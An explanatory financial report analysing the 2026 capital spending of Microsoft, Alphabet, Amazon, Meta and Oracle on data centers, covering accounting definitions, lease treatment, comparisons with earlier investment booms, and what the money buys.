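# Big Tech's capital spending of $230 billion a quarter

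## What capital spending is, and how the five companies came to spend this much

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle run some of the world's largest data centers, buildings full of servers used for cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI). In their latest reported quarters of 2026, the five companies paid a combined $230.4 billion for property and equipment, or about $2.5 billion a day. A year earlier they paid $105.8 billion. Both totals come from a review of company filings in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (November 2026).

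In the same month, 52% of the managers in Bank of America's Global Fund Manager Survey expected at least one AI "hyperscaler" to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. A hyperscaler is a company that runs computing in very large data centers, but the industry has no agreed list of them. Platformonomics's tenth yearly review, *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, covers only Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, on the grounds that nobody else spends on their scale. Platformonomics objects that the bank Morgan Stanley counts 11 hyperscalers and the research firm Synergy counts 21. Oracle, the fifth company in the $230.4 billion total, started spending heavily later than the other four.

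### What the companies sell

Four of the five run cloud businesses, which rent computing power and storage to customers over the internet. Amazon is also an online retailer and builds warehouses, but its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), took 72% of its capital spending in 2025, according to Platformonomics. Microsoft sells software such as Windows and Office alongside its Azure cloud. Its partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave it a reason to build for AI before its rivals did. Alphabet, Google's parent company, sells advertising on its search engine and on YouTube. Its data centers serve those businesses, its cloud customers and its own Gemini AI models, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much it spends on each.

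Oracle sells databases and other business software. Its cloud grew for years without much construction because Oracle reduced the equipment that each new cloud region needs and placed it in other firms' data centers (S&P Global, 2025). That period ended with Stargate, a project with OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank that includes a very large site in Abilene, Texas.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes its money from advertising and has no established cloud business. It builds data centers to target ads and to develop its own AI models.

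Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, divides the companies slightly differently, between Amazon and Oracle, which concentrate on selling computing capacity to others, and Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which also build for their own AI laboratories. Customers pay each month for the servers they rent, but a company has to recover the cost of servers that train its own models less directly, such as through subscriptions or better advertising.

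### Capital expenditure, operating cash flow and free cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that a company expects to use for years, such as servers and buildings. Accountants spread the cost of such an asset over those years and subtract a portion from profit each year, which is called depreciation. Wages and electricity are ordinary expenses. The company uses up what it pays for within the period, so it subtracts the whole cost from that period's profit.

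Take an invented firm that receives 300 from its customers in a year and pays 200 in wages, power and other running costs. The remaining 100 is its operating cash flow, the cash that the business brings in before any capital spending. The firm then buys servers for 120. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus purchases of property and equipment:

100 − 120 = −20

Suppose a firm has 100 left after its running costs and spends 120 on servers. It must cover the other 20 from savings, by borrowing or by selling new shares. If it expects the servers to last five years, it counts a fifth of their price, 24, as an expense in the first year. Leaving aside taxes and older equipment, it reports a profit of 100 − 24 = 76. If it had spent the 120 on extra wages instead, it would have reported a loss of 20.

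In their latest quarter, the five companies generated $198.6 billion from their operations, $31.8 billion less than they spent on property and equipment, according to PYMNTS. A year earlier, they had $61.4 billion left over after such purchases. Those figures imply that operating cash flow grew by about 19% over the year, a healthy rate for companies of this size, while the purchases grew by 118%. The shortfall therefore came from the pace of building, with no sign that the underlying businesses had weakened.

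### From $97 billion a year to $230 billion a quarter

The asset manager Vanguard publishes a yearly series in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. It does not list the companies it includes, but its figure for 2020 matches the one for the five companies in this report given in *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference.

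| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | – |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |

Capital spending rose by almost two thirds between 2020 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year. It fell slightly in 2023, the first year of the AI boom. These figures don't fit easily with *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which dates a "regime shift" in the spending of Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to 2023.

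Platformonomics's account of each company explains most of the discrepancy, because the turning point was 2023 for Microsoft but 2024 for the group as a whole. Microsoft raised its capital spending by 45% in 2023. AWS and Meta cut theirs that year, as Meta redirected its plans towards AI. Google had held its spending flat or lower for a few years and had skipped its usual round of equipment replacement, and its building didn't speed up noticeably until more than a year after ChatGPT's release. In 2024 Microsoft raised its spending by 83%, Google by 63% and Meta by 40%, while AWS doubled its spending.

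Spending has climbed since then, with one visible sign of a slowdown. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed its data-center construction, gave up leases on several gigawatts of capacity and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that forecast a quarter later, and its capital spending still rose by 56% in 2025. Amazon's rose by 61%, Google's by 74% and Meta's by 84%.

Epoch AI, a research group, fitted an exponential curve to the five companies' quarterly filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. It found that spending grew 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%, and so doubled about every 15 months. Growth was faster in the latest quarter, when purchases were more than double those of a year earlier. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI includes new finance leases, which the accounts treat much like purchases made with borrowed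 money, while PYMNTS counts only cash payments. Even so, spending seems to have accelerated again in 2026. In the latest quarter the five companies spent more than in all of 2022 or all of 2023, and nearly as much as in all of 2024. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than $800 billion for the full year, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

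Oracle's spending rose the most abruptly. Platformonomics estimated that everything Oracle had ever spent on capital roughly equaled the increase in Amazon's spending in 2025, about $51 billion. The difference between PYMNTS's totals with and without Oracle implies that the company spent about $28.5 billion from June to August 2026 alone.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $1.1 trillion between the start of 2023 and the end of June 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026). The same four companies took about 25 years to spend their first trillion, according to Platformonomics. Its yearly totals, which include finance leases, add up to $667 billion for 2024 and 2025, so the companies probably spent well over half of the $1.1 trillion in those two years. The $1.1 trillion also includes the first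 half of 2026, so it overlaps with the $745 billion that the four planned to spend that year, although Morales (2026) presents the $745 billion as an addition to the trillion in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*.

### The reasons the companies gave

The companies attributed the increase to AI and the data centers that run it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) collects their statements about 2025. Microsoft assigned nearly all of a planned $80 billion or so to AI data centers. Alphabet assigned "the majority" of $75 billion to servers and data centers, and Amazon "the vast majority" of more than $100 billion to data centers and AI. Meta planned to spend $65 billion. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the company needed the chips and buildings to secure a lead in AI and to build the technology into its social platforms, according to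 *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*.

All three companies whose plans and results can be compared directly spent more than they had announced. Platformonomics puts the year's capital spending at $91.5 billion for Alphabet, $72.2 billion for Meta and $134.7 billion for Amazon. The explanations had changed little by the latest quarter. Amazon said its increase mainly reflected investment in AI, and Oracle cited the expansion of its data centers.

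None of this gives an exact figure for AI spending. Epoch AI checked the companies' earnings calls and concluded that they broadly support AI as the cause of the growth, but that the companies do not disclose how much of the money goes to it. Some of it goes elsewhere. About $38 billion of Amazon's spending in 2025 fell outside AWS, on things like warehouses, trucks and satellites, and part of Google's jump in 2024 may have been replacements delayed by its skipped cycle. Even the companies may find it hard to separate AI spending from the rest, because a server in a cloud data center can run a bank's payroll one day and an AI model the next. Still, the timing and size of the increase make AI the only plausible main cause. The total rose by $175 billion in 2025, compared with some $30 billion a year from ordinary cloud growth before 2023.

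### How large this is beside earlier booms

Economists usually compare investment booms by their share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The spending in Vanguard's series rose from 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 to 1.4% in 2025, based on GDP figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*.

In the latest quarter, the third of 2026, the five companies spent $230.4 billion, which is $922 billion at an annual rate, or 2.8% of US GDP. That share is based on GDP of about $33 trillion, estimated from two sources. FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* put GDP at an annual rate of $32.5 trillion in the second quarter, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annual growth rate of 6.2% for the third.

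This share measures only the size of the spending. The companies also build abroad, and they import much of their equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Klein instead measures what all businesses in the United States spend on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centers. That spending was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a steady average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. By this measure, the boom has raised investment by a little over one percentage point of GDP from its earlier level.

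This spending is usually compared to the telecom build-out of the late 1990s, when companies laid fiber-optic cable for an internet they expected to grow very fast. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, puts the peak of the telecom build-out at 1.2% of GDP in 2000. The five companies now spend more than twice that share. But the telecom figure alone understates the technology boom of the 1990s, because businesses of every kind were also investing heavily in computers and software (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

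Van Nieuwerburgh reaches further back and compares averages over whole booms. The March 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper gives these shares of US GDP:

| Boom | Period | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecom and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |

The September version projects that AI investment will average 3.6% over 2025–2032, more than any of the earlier booms. That figure covers the whole American build-out, whoever owns it, and the power infrastructure it needs. Unlike the figures for the earlier booms, it is a forecast, and it depends on developers finishing what they have announced. The March version of the paper projected 2.8%. Averages also understate how high a boom peaked, and current spending is still modest compared with two earlier highs. One estimate quoted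 by Advisor Perspectives puts railroad investment at 6% of GDP in the late 1800s, and Slok puts the housing boom's 2005 peak at 6.6%.

The five companies' purchases have grown faster as a share of GDP than housing or telecom did in their booms. They rose from about 1.4% of GDP in the third quarter of 2025 to 2.8% a year later, a gain of 1.4 percentage points. In Slok's figures, housing at its fastest, between 2002 and 2005, gained half a point a year, and telecom gained about 0.15.

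## How the $230.4 billion is counted, and why other totals differ

PYMNTS's total adds up purchases of property and equipment, a single line in each company's cash flow statement, which records money received and paid out. The line includes all such purchases, from AI servers to delivery vans, and counts what a company paid during the quarter, even if the goods arrived in a different one.

| Company | Quarter | Latest ($ billion) | Year earlier ($ billion) | Change |
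|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July–September | about 77 | 35.1 | about +120% |
| Alphabet | July–September | 51.4 | 24.0 | +114% |
| Microsoft | July–September | 39.4 | about 19 | just over double |
| Meta | July–September | about 34 | about 19 | about +80% |
| Oracle | June–August | 28.5 | 8.5 | +235% |
| Total | | 230.4 | 105.8 | +118% |

Alphabet and Oracle are the simplest cases. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the latest quarterly count from Platformonomics, puts Alphabet's spending at $51.36 billion, up 114%. Oracle's rose from $8.5 billion to $28.5 billion, according to a Chinese news report on its results (凤凰网科技, *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元*, 2026).

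The four figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the totals and other numbers the companies published. In the latest quarter, subtracting Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle from the total leaves $111.2 billion for Amazon and Meta together. Meta reported capital expenditure of $34.91 billion, including some lease payments, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Its purchases alone cannot have exceeded that, so Amazon must have paid at least $76.3 billion. Amazon cannot have paid more than $78.7 billion, Fitzgerald's figure for its purchases and new finance leases combined. Any error in the Amazon estimate is offset by an equal and opposite error in the Meta estimate, so the total stays the same.

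The year-earlier figures can be worked out in a similar way. Subtracting Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle's spending from the $105.8 billion total leaves $38.2 billion for Meta and Microsoft. Meta's capital expenditure, again including lease payments, was about $19.4 billion, so Microsoft paid at least $18.8 billion. Microsoft's cash spending has since more than doubled, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), so it must have paid less than $19.7 billion.

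Oracle's quarter ends earlier than the others', but this makes little difference to the total. Its purchases more than tripled in a year, or grew by roughly 10% a month, so a quarter ending in September might have added $3 billion, a little over 1% of the five companies' total. The year-earlier total has the same mismatch, so the growth rate barely changes. Epoch AI treats Oracle's quarters in much the same way, assigning each to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. The names of the quarters are more likely to confuse readers, because Microsoft and Oracle call this one the first quarter of fiscal 2027, while the other three call it the third quarter of 2026.

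### Three ways to count a lease

Most of the disagreement between published totals comes from finance leases. Suppose a company leases a data center for ten years on terms close to a purchase. The accounts show a building worth 100 and a debt of 100, and the company repays 10 of that debt each year, plus interest. There are three ways to count this as capital spending:

- Purchases of property and equipment include none of it, in any year. The repayments appear elsewhere in the cash flow statement, alongside repayments of other debt.
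- Purchases plus new finance leases include 100 in the first year and nothing afterwards.
- Purchases plus principal payments on finance leases include 10 every year.

Microsoft includes new finance leases in the capital expenditure it announces. Meta includes principal payments on finance leases, so a large new lease hardly changes its figure at first. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) confirms that Alphabet's announced figure equals its cash purchases. Amazon forecasts "cash CapEx", which excludes new finance leases, and Fitzgerald adds them back.

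### Microsoft's two figures

Microsoft announced capital expenditure of $45.2 billion for the quarter, but its cash flow statement shows payments of $39.4 billion. New finance leases account for $5.2 billion of the $5.8 billion difference, leaving about $0.6 billion unaccounted for. PYMNTS notes that simple addition does not reconcile the figures, because the larger one includes more than cash paid.

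The remainder is probably due to timing. If a server arrives in September and Microsoft pays for it in October, the server can count as capital expenditure in one quarter and as a cash payment in the next. Amazon (2025) discloses this effect in its own accounts. The value of equipment it had received but not yet paid for rose by $3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, almost a tenth of what it paid for property and equipment that quarter. A discrepancy of $0.6 billion at Microsoft is therefore unremarkable.

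A year earlier, Microsoft announced $34.9 billion in capital spending including finance leases, according to Converge Digest, and paid about $19 billion in cash. The gap, made up of leases and deliveries not yet paid for, was about $16 billion, compared with $5.8 billion now.

News reports often don't say which measure they use. GeekWire, for example, described Microsoft's $34.9 billion figure from last year, which included leases, simply as capital expenditures. On a consistent basis, Microsoft's spending has since grown by 30% with leases and slightly more than doubled in cash. Comparing the $34.9 billion with this year's $39.4 billion in cash would give growth of only 13%, while comparing last year's cash with this year's lease-inclusive figure would give roughly 135%.

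### Amazon's three figures

Amazon also recovers some of its spending by selling property and equipment and collecting incentives tied to its purchases. It subtracts this money from its spending when it calculates free cash flow, and the net figure is a third measure of capital spending.

| Measure | Third quarter 2025 ($ billion) | Third quarter 2026 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash purchases, minus proceeds and incentives | 34.2 | 75.9 | +122% |
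| Cash purchases | 35.1 | about 77 | about +120% |
| Cash purchases plus new finance leases | 36.1 | 78.7 | +118% |

The 2025 column comes from Amazon's own cash flow statement. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's earnings call, gives the $75.9 billion and describes it only as capital spending. It must be the net figure, or close to it, because Amazon paid at least $76.3 billion. The 2025 statement also confirms that Fitzgerald counts purchases plus new finance leases. These came to $36.07 billion in the 2025 quarter, and $78.73 billion is 118% more, the growth rate that Fitzgerald reports.

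The choice of measure matters far less for Amazon than for Microsoft. Amazon's three figures for the latest quarter are within $3 billion of each other, and each more than doubled.

D'Innocenzio gives Amazon's 2025 capital spending as $128 billion, while Platformonomics gives $134.7 billion. The lower number is consistent with subtracting proceeds and leaving out leases. It is also the better one to compare with Amazon's 2026 forecast of about $220 billion, because that forecast is for cash spending.

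### From $230.4 billion to $210 billion

Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald's total is about $20 billion lower than PYMNTS's, even though it includes leases that PYMNTS omits.

| Step | Latest ($ billion) | Year earlier ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, cash purchases | 230.4 | 105.8 | +118% |
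| Take out Oracle | −28.5 | −8.5 | |
| Four companies, cash purchases | 201.9 | 97.3 | +108% |
| Add Microsoft's leases and timing differences | +5.8 | about +16 | |
| Add Amazon's new finance leases and Meta's lease payments | +2.5 | about +1 | |
| Four companies, Fitzgerald's total | 210.2 | about 114 | +84% |

Alphabet needs no adjustment, because its figure is the same in both totals.

The table also shows that the $210 billion combines several definitions. It includes the full value of Microsoft's new leases and deliveries the company had not yet paid for. For Amazon it adds new leases to cash payments, for Meta it adds repayments of old leases, and for Alphabet it uses cash payments alone. Epoch AI applies a single definition to all five companies, but uses the closest available accounting item where a company does not report the exact one.

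Full-year forecasts mix the definitions in the same way. In July, the four companies' forecasts totaled $720–745 billion, according to Fitzgerald, so the Financial Times count of $745 billion was the top of a range. By the end of October, the range was $720–740 billion. Microsoft had lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other firms were late delivering capacity, and Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion.

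### Whether spending doubled

The five companies' cash payments rose by 118%, while the four-company total with leases rose by 84%. Without Oracle, by far the fastest-growing of the five, the increase in cash payments falls to 108%. The remaining gap of 24 percentage points comes from the change of measure.

Nearly all of that comes from Microsoft. Using its cash payments instead of its announced capital expenditure in both years, and leaving the rest of Fitzgerald's total unchanged, raises growth from 84% to about 107%. Amazon's and Meta's leases are too small to have much effect.

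Part of the reason is that, during the year, Microsoft changed how it accounts for long-term data-center leases. In July 2026, after the change, it forecast lower capital expenditure than Wall Street had expected, but said its spending plans were the same as before, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026). Some leases that would have counted as capital expenditure before presumably no longer do. The 84% therefore understates the growth, because it compares 2025 spending under a wider definition with 2026 spending under a narrower one.

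The late deliveries had a smaller effect. Microsoft had forecast $50 billion for the quarter and reported $45.2 billion. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said some computing capacity from other firms would arrive in the second half of the fiscal year instead, as 格隆汇 reported. With the $4.8 billion difference included, the four-company total would have grown by 88%.

These two factors probably do not explain the whole gap. To grow by 108%, the lease-inclusive total would have had to reach about $237 billion, $27 billion more than it did. The late deliveries explain about $5 billion of that. The accounting change would have to explain the other $22 billion in a single quarter, which is more than the entire $16 billion difference between Microsoft's two figures a year earlier.

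The cash measure has the opposite bias, because in 2025 Microsoft obtained a lot of capacity that it did not pay for in cash that quarter, so its cash payments started from a low base. Under a consistent definition, the four companies' spending, including leases, probably grew by between 84% and 108%.

Including finance leases makes much less difference over longer periods. Epoch AI found that the five companies' cash purchases grew by about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 72% when finance leases are included. The two measures diverge unusually far in the latest quarter.

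### Oracle's lower figure

Oracle published two capital expenditure figures for its latest quarter, the $28.5 billion in PYMNTS's total and a lower one of $18 billion. The $10.5 billion difference is advance payments from customers and credit from suppliers, according to *Oracle, Capital Expenditure by Another Name* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). *甲骨文电话会* (龙) reports from Oracle's earnings call that the company expects capital expenditure of $90–95 billion for the whole fiscal year, but "net cash" capital expenditure of no more than $70 billion.

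The lower figure is useful for judging how much money Oracle has to find itself, but it is a poor measure of how much Oracle is building, because a server costs the same whoever pays for it. The other companies' figures have no direct equivalent, so using it for Oracle alone would make the comparison with Amazon or Microsoft less consistent. It would also reduce the five-company total to about $220 billion.

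### How much of the total is for AI

Amazon's spending contains the largest identifiable amount that has little to do with data centers. Fitzgerald puts capital expenditure at AWS at $51.1 billion for the quarter and gives this as over 73% of Amazon's total. The dollar figures do not support that percentage:

51.1 ÷ 78.73 = 64.9%

Dividing by one of Amazon's cash figures instead raises AWS's share only to 66% or 67%. If the 73% figure were correct, AWS would have spent about $57.5 billion. The lower share seems more likely, because Fitzgerald also describes it as a relative decline, and 73% would be slightly above AWS's 72% share for all of 2025.

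Amazon therefore spent about $27.6 billion outside AWS, up from about $10.8 billion a year earlier, going by Fitzgerald's growth rates. This spending grew even faster than AWS spending did. It includes warehouses, their robots, and satellites for Amazon Leo, an internet service. om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026) lists Leo among the reasons for the size of Amazon's spending plan. Amazon is also developing Zoox robotaxis and expanding its grocery business.

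The $27.6 billion is about 12% of the five companies' total. With this spending excluded from both years, the total still grew by about 113%, so warehouses and satellites did not cause the doubling. Over the 12 months to September, Amazon's spending, net of proceeds and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion, an increase that Amazon (2026) attributes mainly to AI.

The other 88% is closer to an upper limit on AI's share than an estimate, since it still includes ordinary cloud servers, offices and replacement equipment. Alphabet said that the vast majority of its $51.4 billion went into technical infrastructure to support its AI investments, but "vast majority" could mean 80% or 95%. It is also unclear how much of Amazon's spending should count as AI. D'Innocenzio lists robots, semiconductors and satellites as parts of the $220 billion plan, and the semiconductors include chips that Amazon designs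 for AI. Warehouse robots may depend on AI too, although they are unrelated to selling computing power.

### What the total leaves out

The $230.4 billion leaves out part of the cost of the computing capacity that the five companies use. The largest omission is leased property. Besides finance leases, the companies have operating leases, which they account for more like ordinary rent. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon took on $5.1 billion of assets under operating leases, five times as much as under finance leases. It paid $4.2 billion in cash on its operating leases that quarter. These payments cover all kinds of property and equipment, and Amazon deducts them as running costs, so they reduce its operating cash flow and do not appear as purchases.

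Every version of the total excludes leases that have not begun. At the end of 2025, the five companies had signed $662 billion of data-center leases that had yet to start, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, as reported by Fortune (2026). That sum covers many years of payments, so it is not comparable with one quarter's spending. Any of these leases that the companies classify as finance leases will enter the lease-inclusive totals as the buildings open.

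Companies also rent computing capacity from other cloud providers. Alphabet has been doing this because it cannot build fast enough, and the cost reduces its operating margin, according to S&P Global (2026). Alphabet records the rent as an expense, not as capital spending. Microsoft evidently counts at least some capacity from other firms as capital spending, since late deliveries of that capacity lowered its capital spending forecast. Companies can therefore obtain extra servers in similar ways but report them differently.

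Some equipment is never recorded in the companies' property accounts. Oracle lets certain customers supply their own hardware for its data centers, and whoever buys that hardware records the cost. Alphabet builds systems around its own AI chips, called TPUs, to sell to other companies. These systems count as inventory, and Fitzgerald's account of Alphabet's earnings call mentions a build-up of this inventory as one of the drains on its cash. Meta's figure also mostly excludes the data centers it owns jointly with investors.

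Cash flow statements list acquisitions on their own line, so the price of buying a data-center developer doesn't count as a purchase of property and equipment, but whatever the developer builds afterwards does. Alphabet said it raised its 2026 spending forecast in the spring because of its acquisition of Intersect, a data-center business, according to om.co.

Finally, the total covers only five builders. It excludes Chinese technology companies, AI developers that build for themselves, and specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Adding their spending to a total that includes leases can count the same servers twice, once when a specialist company buys them and again when Microsoft records a finance lease on them. Counting only cash purchases mostly avoids this problem. Meta, for instance, signed a new agreement with AWS during the quarter, and any servers it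 rents there count once, when Amazon pays for them.

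## What the money buys

About two thirds of the companies' spending on data centers goes to computing equipment, meaning processors, memory and the network that connects them. The rest pays for land, buildings, cooling and power supply.

Alphabet gives the clearest breakdown. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% went to data centers, according to the earnings-call remarks that Fitzgerald quotes. If technical infrastructure made up 90% of Alphabet's $51.4 billion in capital spending, the company spent about $30 billion on equipment and $16 billion on buildings.

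Microsoft divides its capital spending into short-lived and long-lived assets. The short-lived assets are mostly CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any server, and GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. The long-lived assets are mainly data centers.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Short-lived share | Short-lived ($ billion) | Long-lived ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
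| July–September 2025 | 34.9 | about half | 17 | 17 |
| January–March 2026 | 31.9 | about two thirds | 21 | 11 |
| April–June 2026 | 41.0 | about two thirds | 27 | 14 |
| July–September 2026 | 45.2 | about three quarters | 34 | 11 |

CIO Dive reported the share for the 2025 quarter, and the others come from Microsoft's earnings calls, most recently the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The last two columns apply those shares to the total.

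Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled over the year, while its spending on long-lived assets fell by about a third. The company was still expanding, adding 24 data centers in the latest quarter. A change in its lease accounting can explain the whole fall. In July it lengthened the assumed life of its buildings, which moves many new data-center leases out of capital expenditure. It cut its capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion for this reason alone. Adding half of that $15 billion back to the latest quarter would raise long-lived spending to about $19 billion and lower the short-lived share to 64%, almost the same as Alphabet's.

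Microsoft recorded $7.4 billion of finance leases in the quarter, according to its earnings call, more than the $5.2 billion given elsewhere. If the higher figure is right, the company paid about $1.6 billion more in cash than the value of the equipment and buildings it received.

For Amazon, the closest figure to an equipment share is a split by business, with about 65% of its spending going to AWS, its cloud division. Meta and Oracle probably spend a larger share on equipment than Alphabet does, because others fund some of the buildings they use. Meta's joint data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas are expected to cost $41 billion, of which outside investors are to pay 80%. Oracle puts much of its equipment in other firms' buildings.

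Excluding Amazon's spending outside AWS, such as on warehouses and satellites, the five companies spent about $200 billion in the latest quarter. If two thirds is the typical share for computing equipment, they spent roughly $135 billion on equipment and $65 billion on buildings and their power and cooling.

### The cost of a gigawatt

The industry measures data centers by the power they can use, because power limits how many servers a site can run. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion for each gigawatt of server power:

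| Item | Cost per gigawatt of server power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, networking and other computing hardware | $30 billion | 68% |
| Mechanical and electrical equipment, buildings, construction labor and land | $14 billion | 32% |

This split is very close to Alphabet's, although Epoch AI's estimate is for the largest AI sites and Alphabet's figure covers everything it builds.

A site draws more power than its servers use, because it also needs power for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI therefore puts the cost per gigawatt of total facility power at around $30 billion, lower than the cost per gigawatt of server power. Published costs per gigawatt differ partly because some count only the servers' power and others count the whole facility's.

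About 68 cents of each dollar spent on such a site buys computing hardware. The most expensive item is the AI accelerator, a GPU or a similar chip, which comes in a package with stacks of very fast memory. Suppliers mount the accelerators in servers with CPUs and ordinary memory, stack the servers in racks, and link the racks so that thousands of chips can work on the same model.

Very little of the money spent on a data center goes to the foundry, the company that manufactures the processors. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated that the foundry receives about $1.1 billion per gigawatt for the GPUs in a data center built around Nvidia's GB200 system. That is 2.5–3% of the capital cost, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The foundry would receive about $0.3 billion more if it also made the CPUs. The price of a GPU also covers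 its memory, packaging and design, as well as Nvidia's profit.

The other 32 cents pays for the site. Substations and transformers lower the grid's high voltage to a level the equipment can use, and batteries and generators take over if the supply fails. Nearly all the electricity the servers use turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove. Air is enough for ordinary servers, but the densest AI racks need liquid piped close to the chips. In a separate cost model, Epoch AI adds 7–10% to construction costs for liquid cooling. Applied to the $14 billion above, that would be about $1 billion per gigawatt.

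Rasgon estimated that electricity for a gigawatt site costs about $1.3 billion a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company can therefore afford to pay much more for power if that gets tens of billions of dollars of equipment running sooner.

### How much of the growth is higher prices

In April 2026, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion it then expected to spend that year to higher component prices. Without those increases, the same purchases would have cost about $165 billion, so they added about 15%. Some of the spending was for land and concrete, which contain none of these components, so the cost of computing equipment must have risen by more than 15%. If equipment made up two thirds of the $190 billion, its cost rose by about 25%.

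Microsoft spent $31.9 billion in the first quarter of the year and forecast more than $40 billion for the second. Component prices accounted for about $5 billion of the rise, more than half of the $9.1 billion by which its spending actually grew.

Memory was a large part of the problem. In October, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company's spending on short-lived assets included higher memory and storage costs, and she expected them to add to spending again in the first half of 2027. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the rising cost of memory and other important components, according to 鲍. Amazon listed the supply of memory chips among the risks to its forecast.

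The same memory shortage also raised the price of personal computers, which is evidence that the companies were not simply choosing more expensive servers. In April, Microsoft forecast that its sales of Windows to PC makers would fall by a high-teens percentage. It attributed about six points of that fall to a weaker PC market, as memory costs pushed up prices. PC makers had also been building up stock as memory prices rose.

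Microsoft's figure gives a sense of scale, though no comparable figure covers all five companies. The table shows how much of the increase from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion would be due to price under different assumptions. In the table, volume means spending at the previous year's prices.

| Assumed price increase | Growth in volume | Share of the spending increase due to price |
|---|---|---|
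| 10% | 98% | 17% |
| 15% | 89% | 24% |
| 25% | 74% | 37% |
| 37% | 59% | 50% |

If prices rose by Microsoft's figure of 15%, they would account for about a quarter of the year's growth in spending, and buying more would account for the rest. For prices to account for half of the growth, they would have to have risen by 37% across everything the companies bought, including buildings and delivery vans.

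The 15% is a rough guide. Hood did not say which earlier prices the company was comparing with, and the forecast dates from April, before two more quarters of expensive memory. It also covers only components, so any rise in construction costs would be extra. Other companies may have paid less than Microsoft if they had long-term supply contracts, or more if they bought late. Even so, the purchases probably grew by well over half after inflation.

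Price and volume are also hard to separate when the product keeps changing. A new AI chip can cost more than the one it replaces but less per unit of computing power. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also calculated that the five companies' capital spending grew 72% a year from 2023 to 2025. The two figures cover different buyers and slightly different periods, but together they imply that each dollar bought about 45% more computing power every year. Higher memory prices would have reduced this gain in 2026 but not necessarily ended it.

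### Chips the companies design themselves

Nvidia can charge far more for a GPU than it costs to make, which gives its largest customers a reason to design their own chips. If a chip costs $25 to make, a seller with a gross margin of 75% charges $100 for it, while one with a margin of 50% charges $50. Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, so it still pays a supplier's margin.

The saving on a whole data center is smaller than this example suggests, because memory, networking, buildings and power cost much the same whoever designs the processor. Rasgon estimated that with custom chips sold at margins of around 50%, the same capital would pay for nearly 19% more racks, making each about 16% cheaper. Some of the saving is offset by the wages of the engineers who design the chips, which count as research expenses instead of capital spending.

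Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, because the newer chips are also more powerful.

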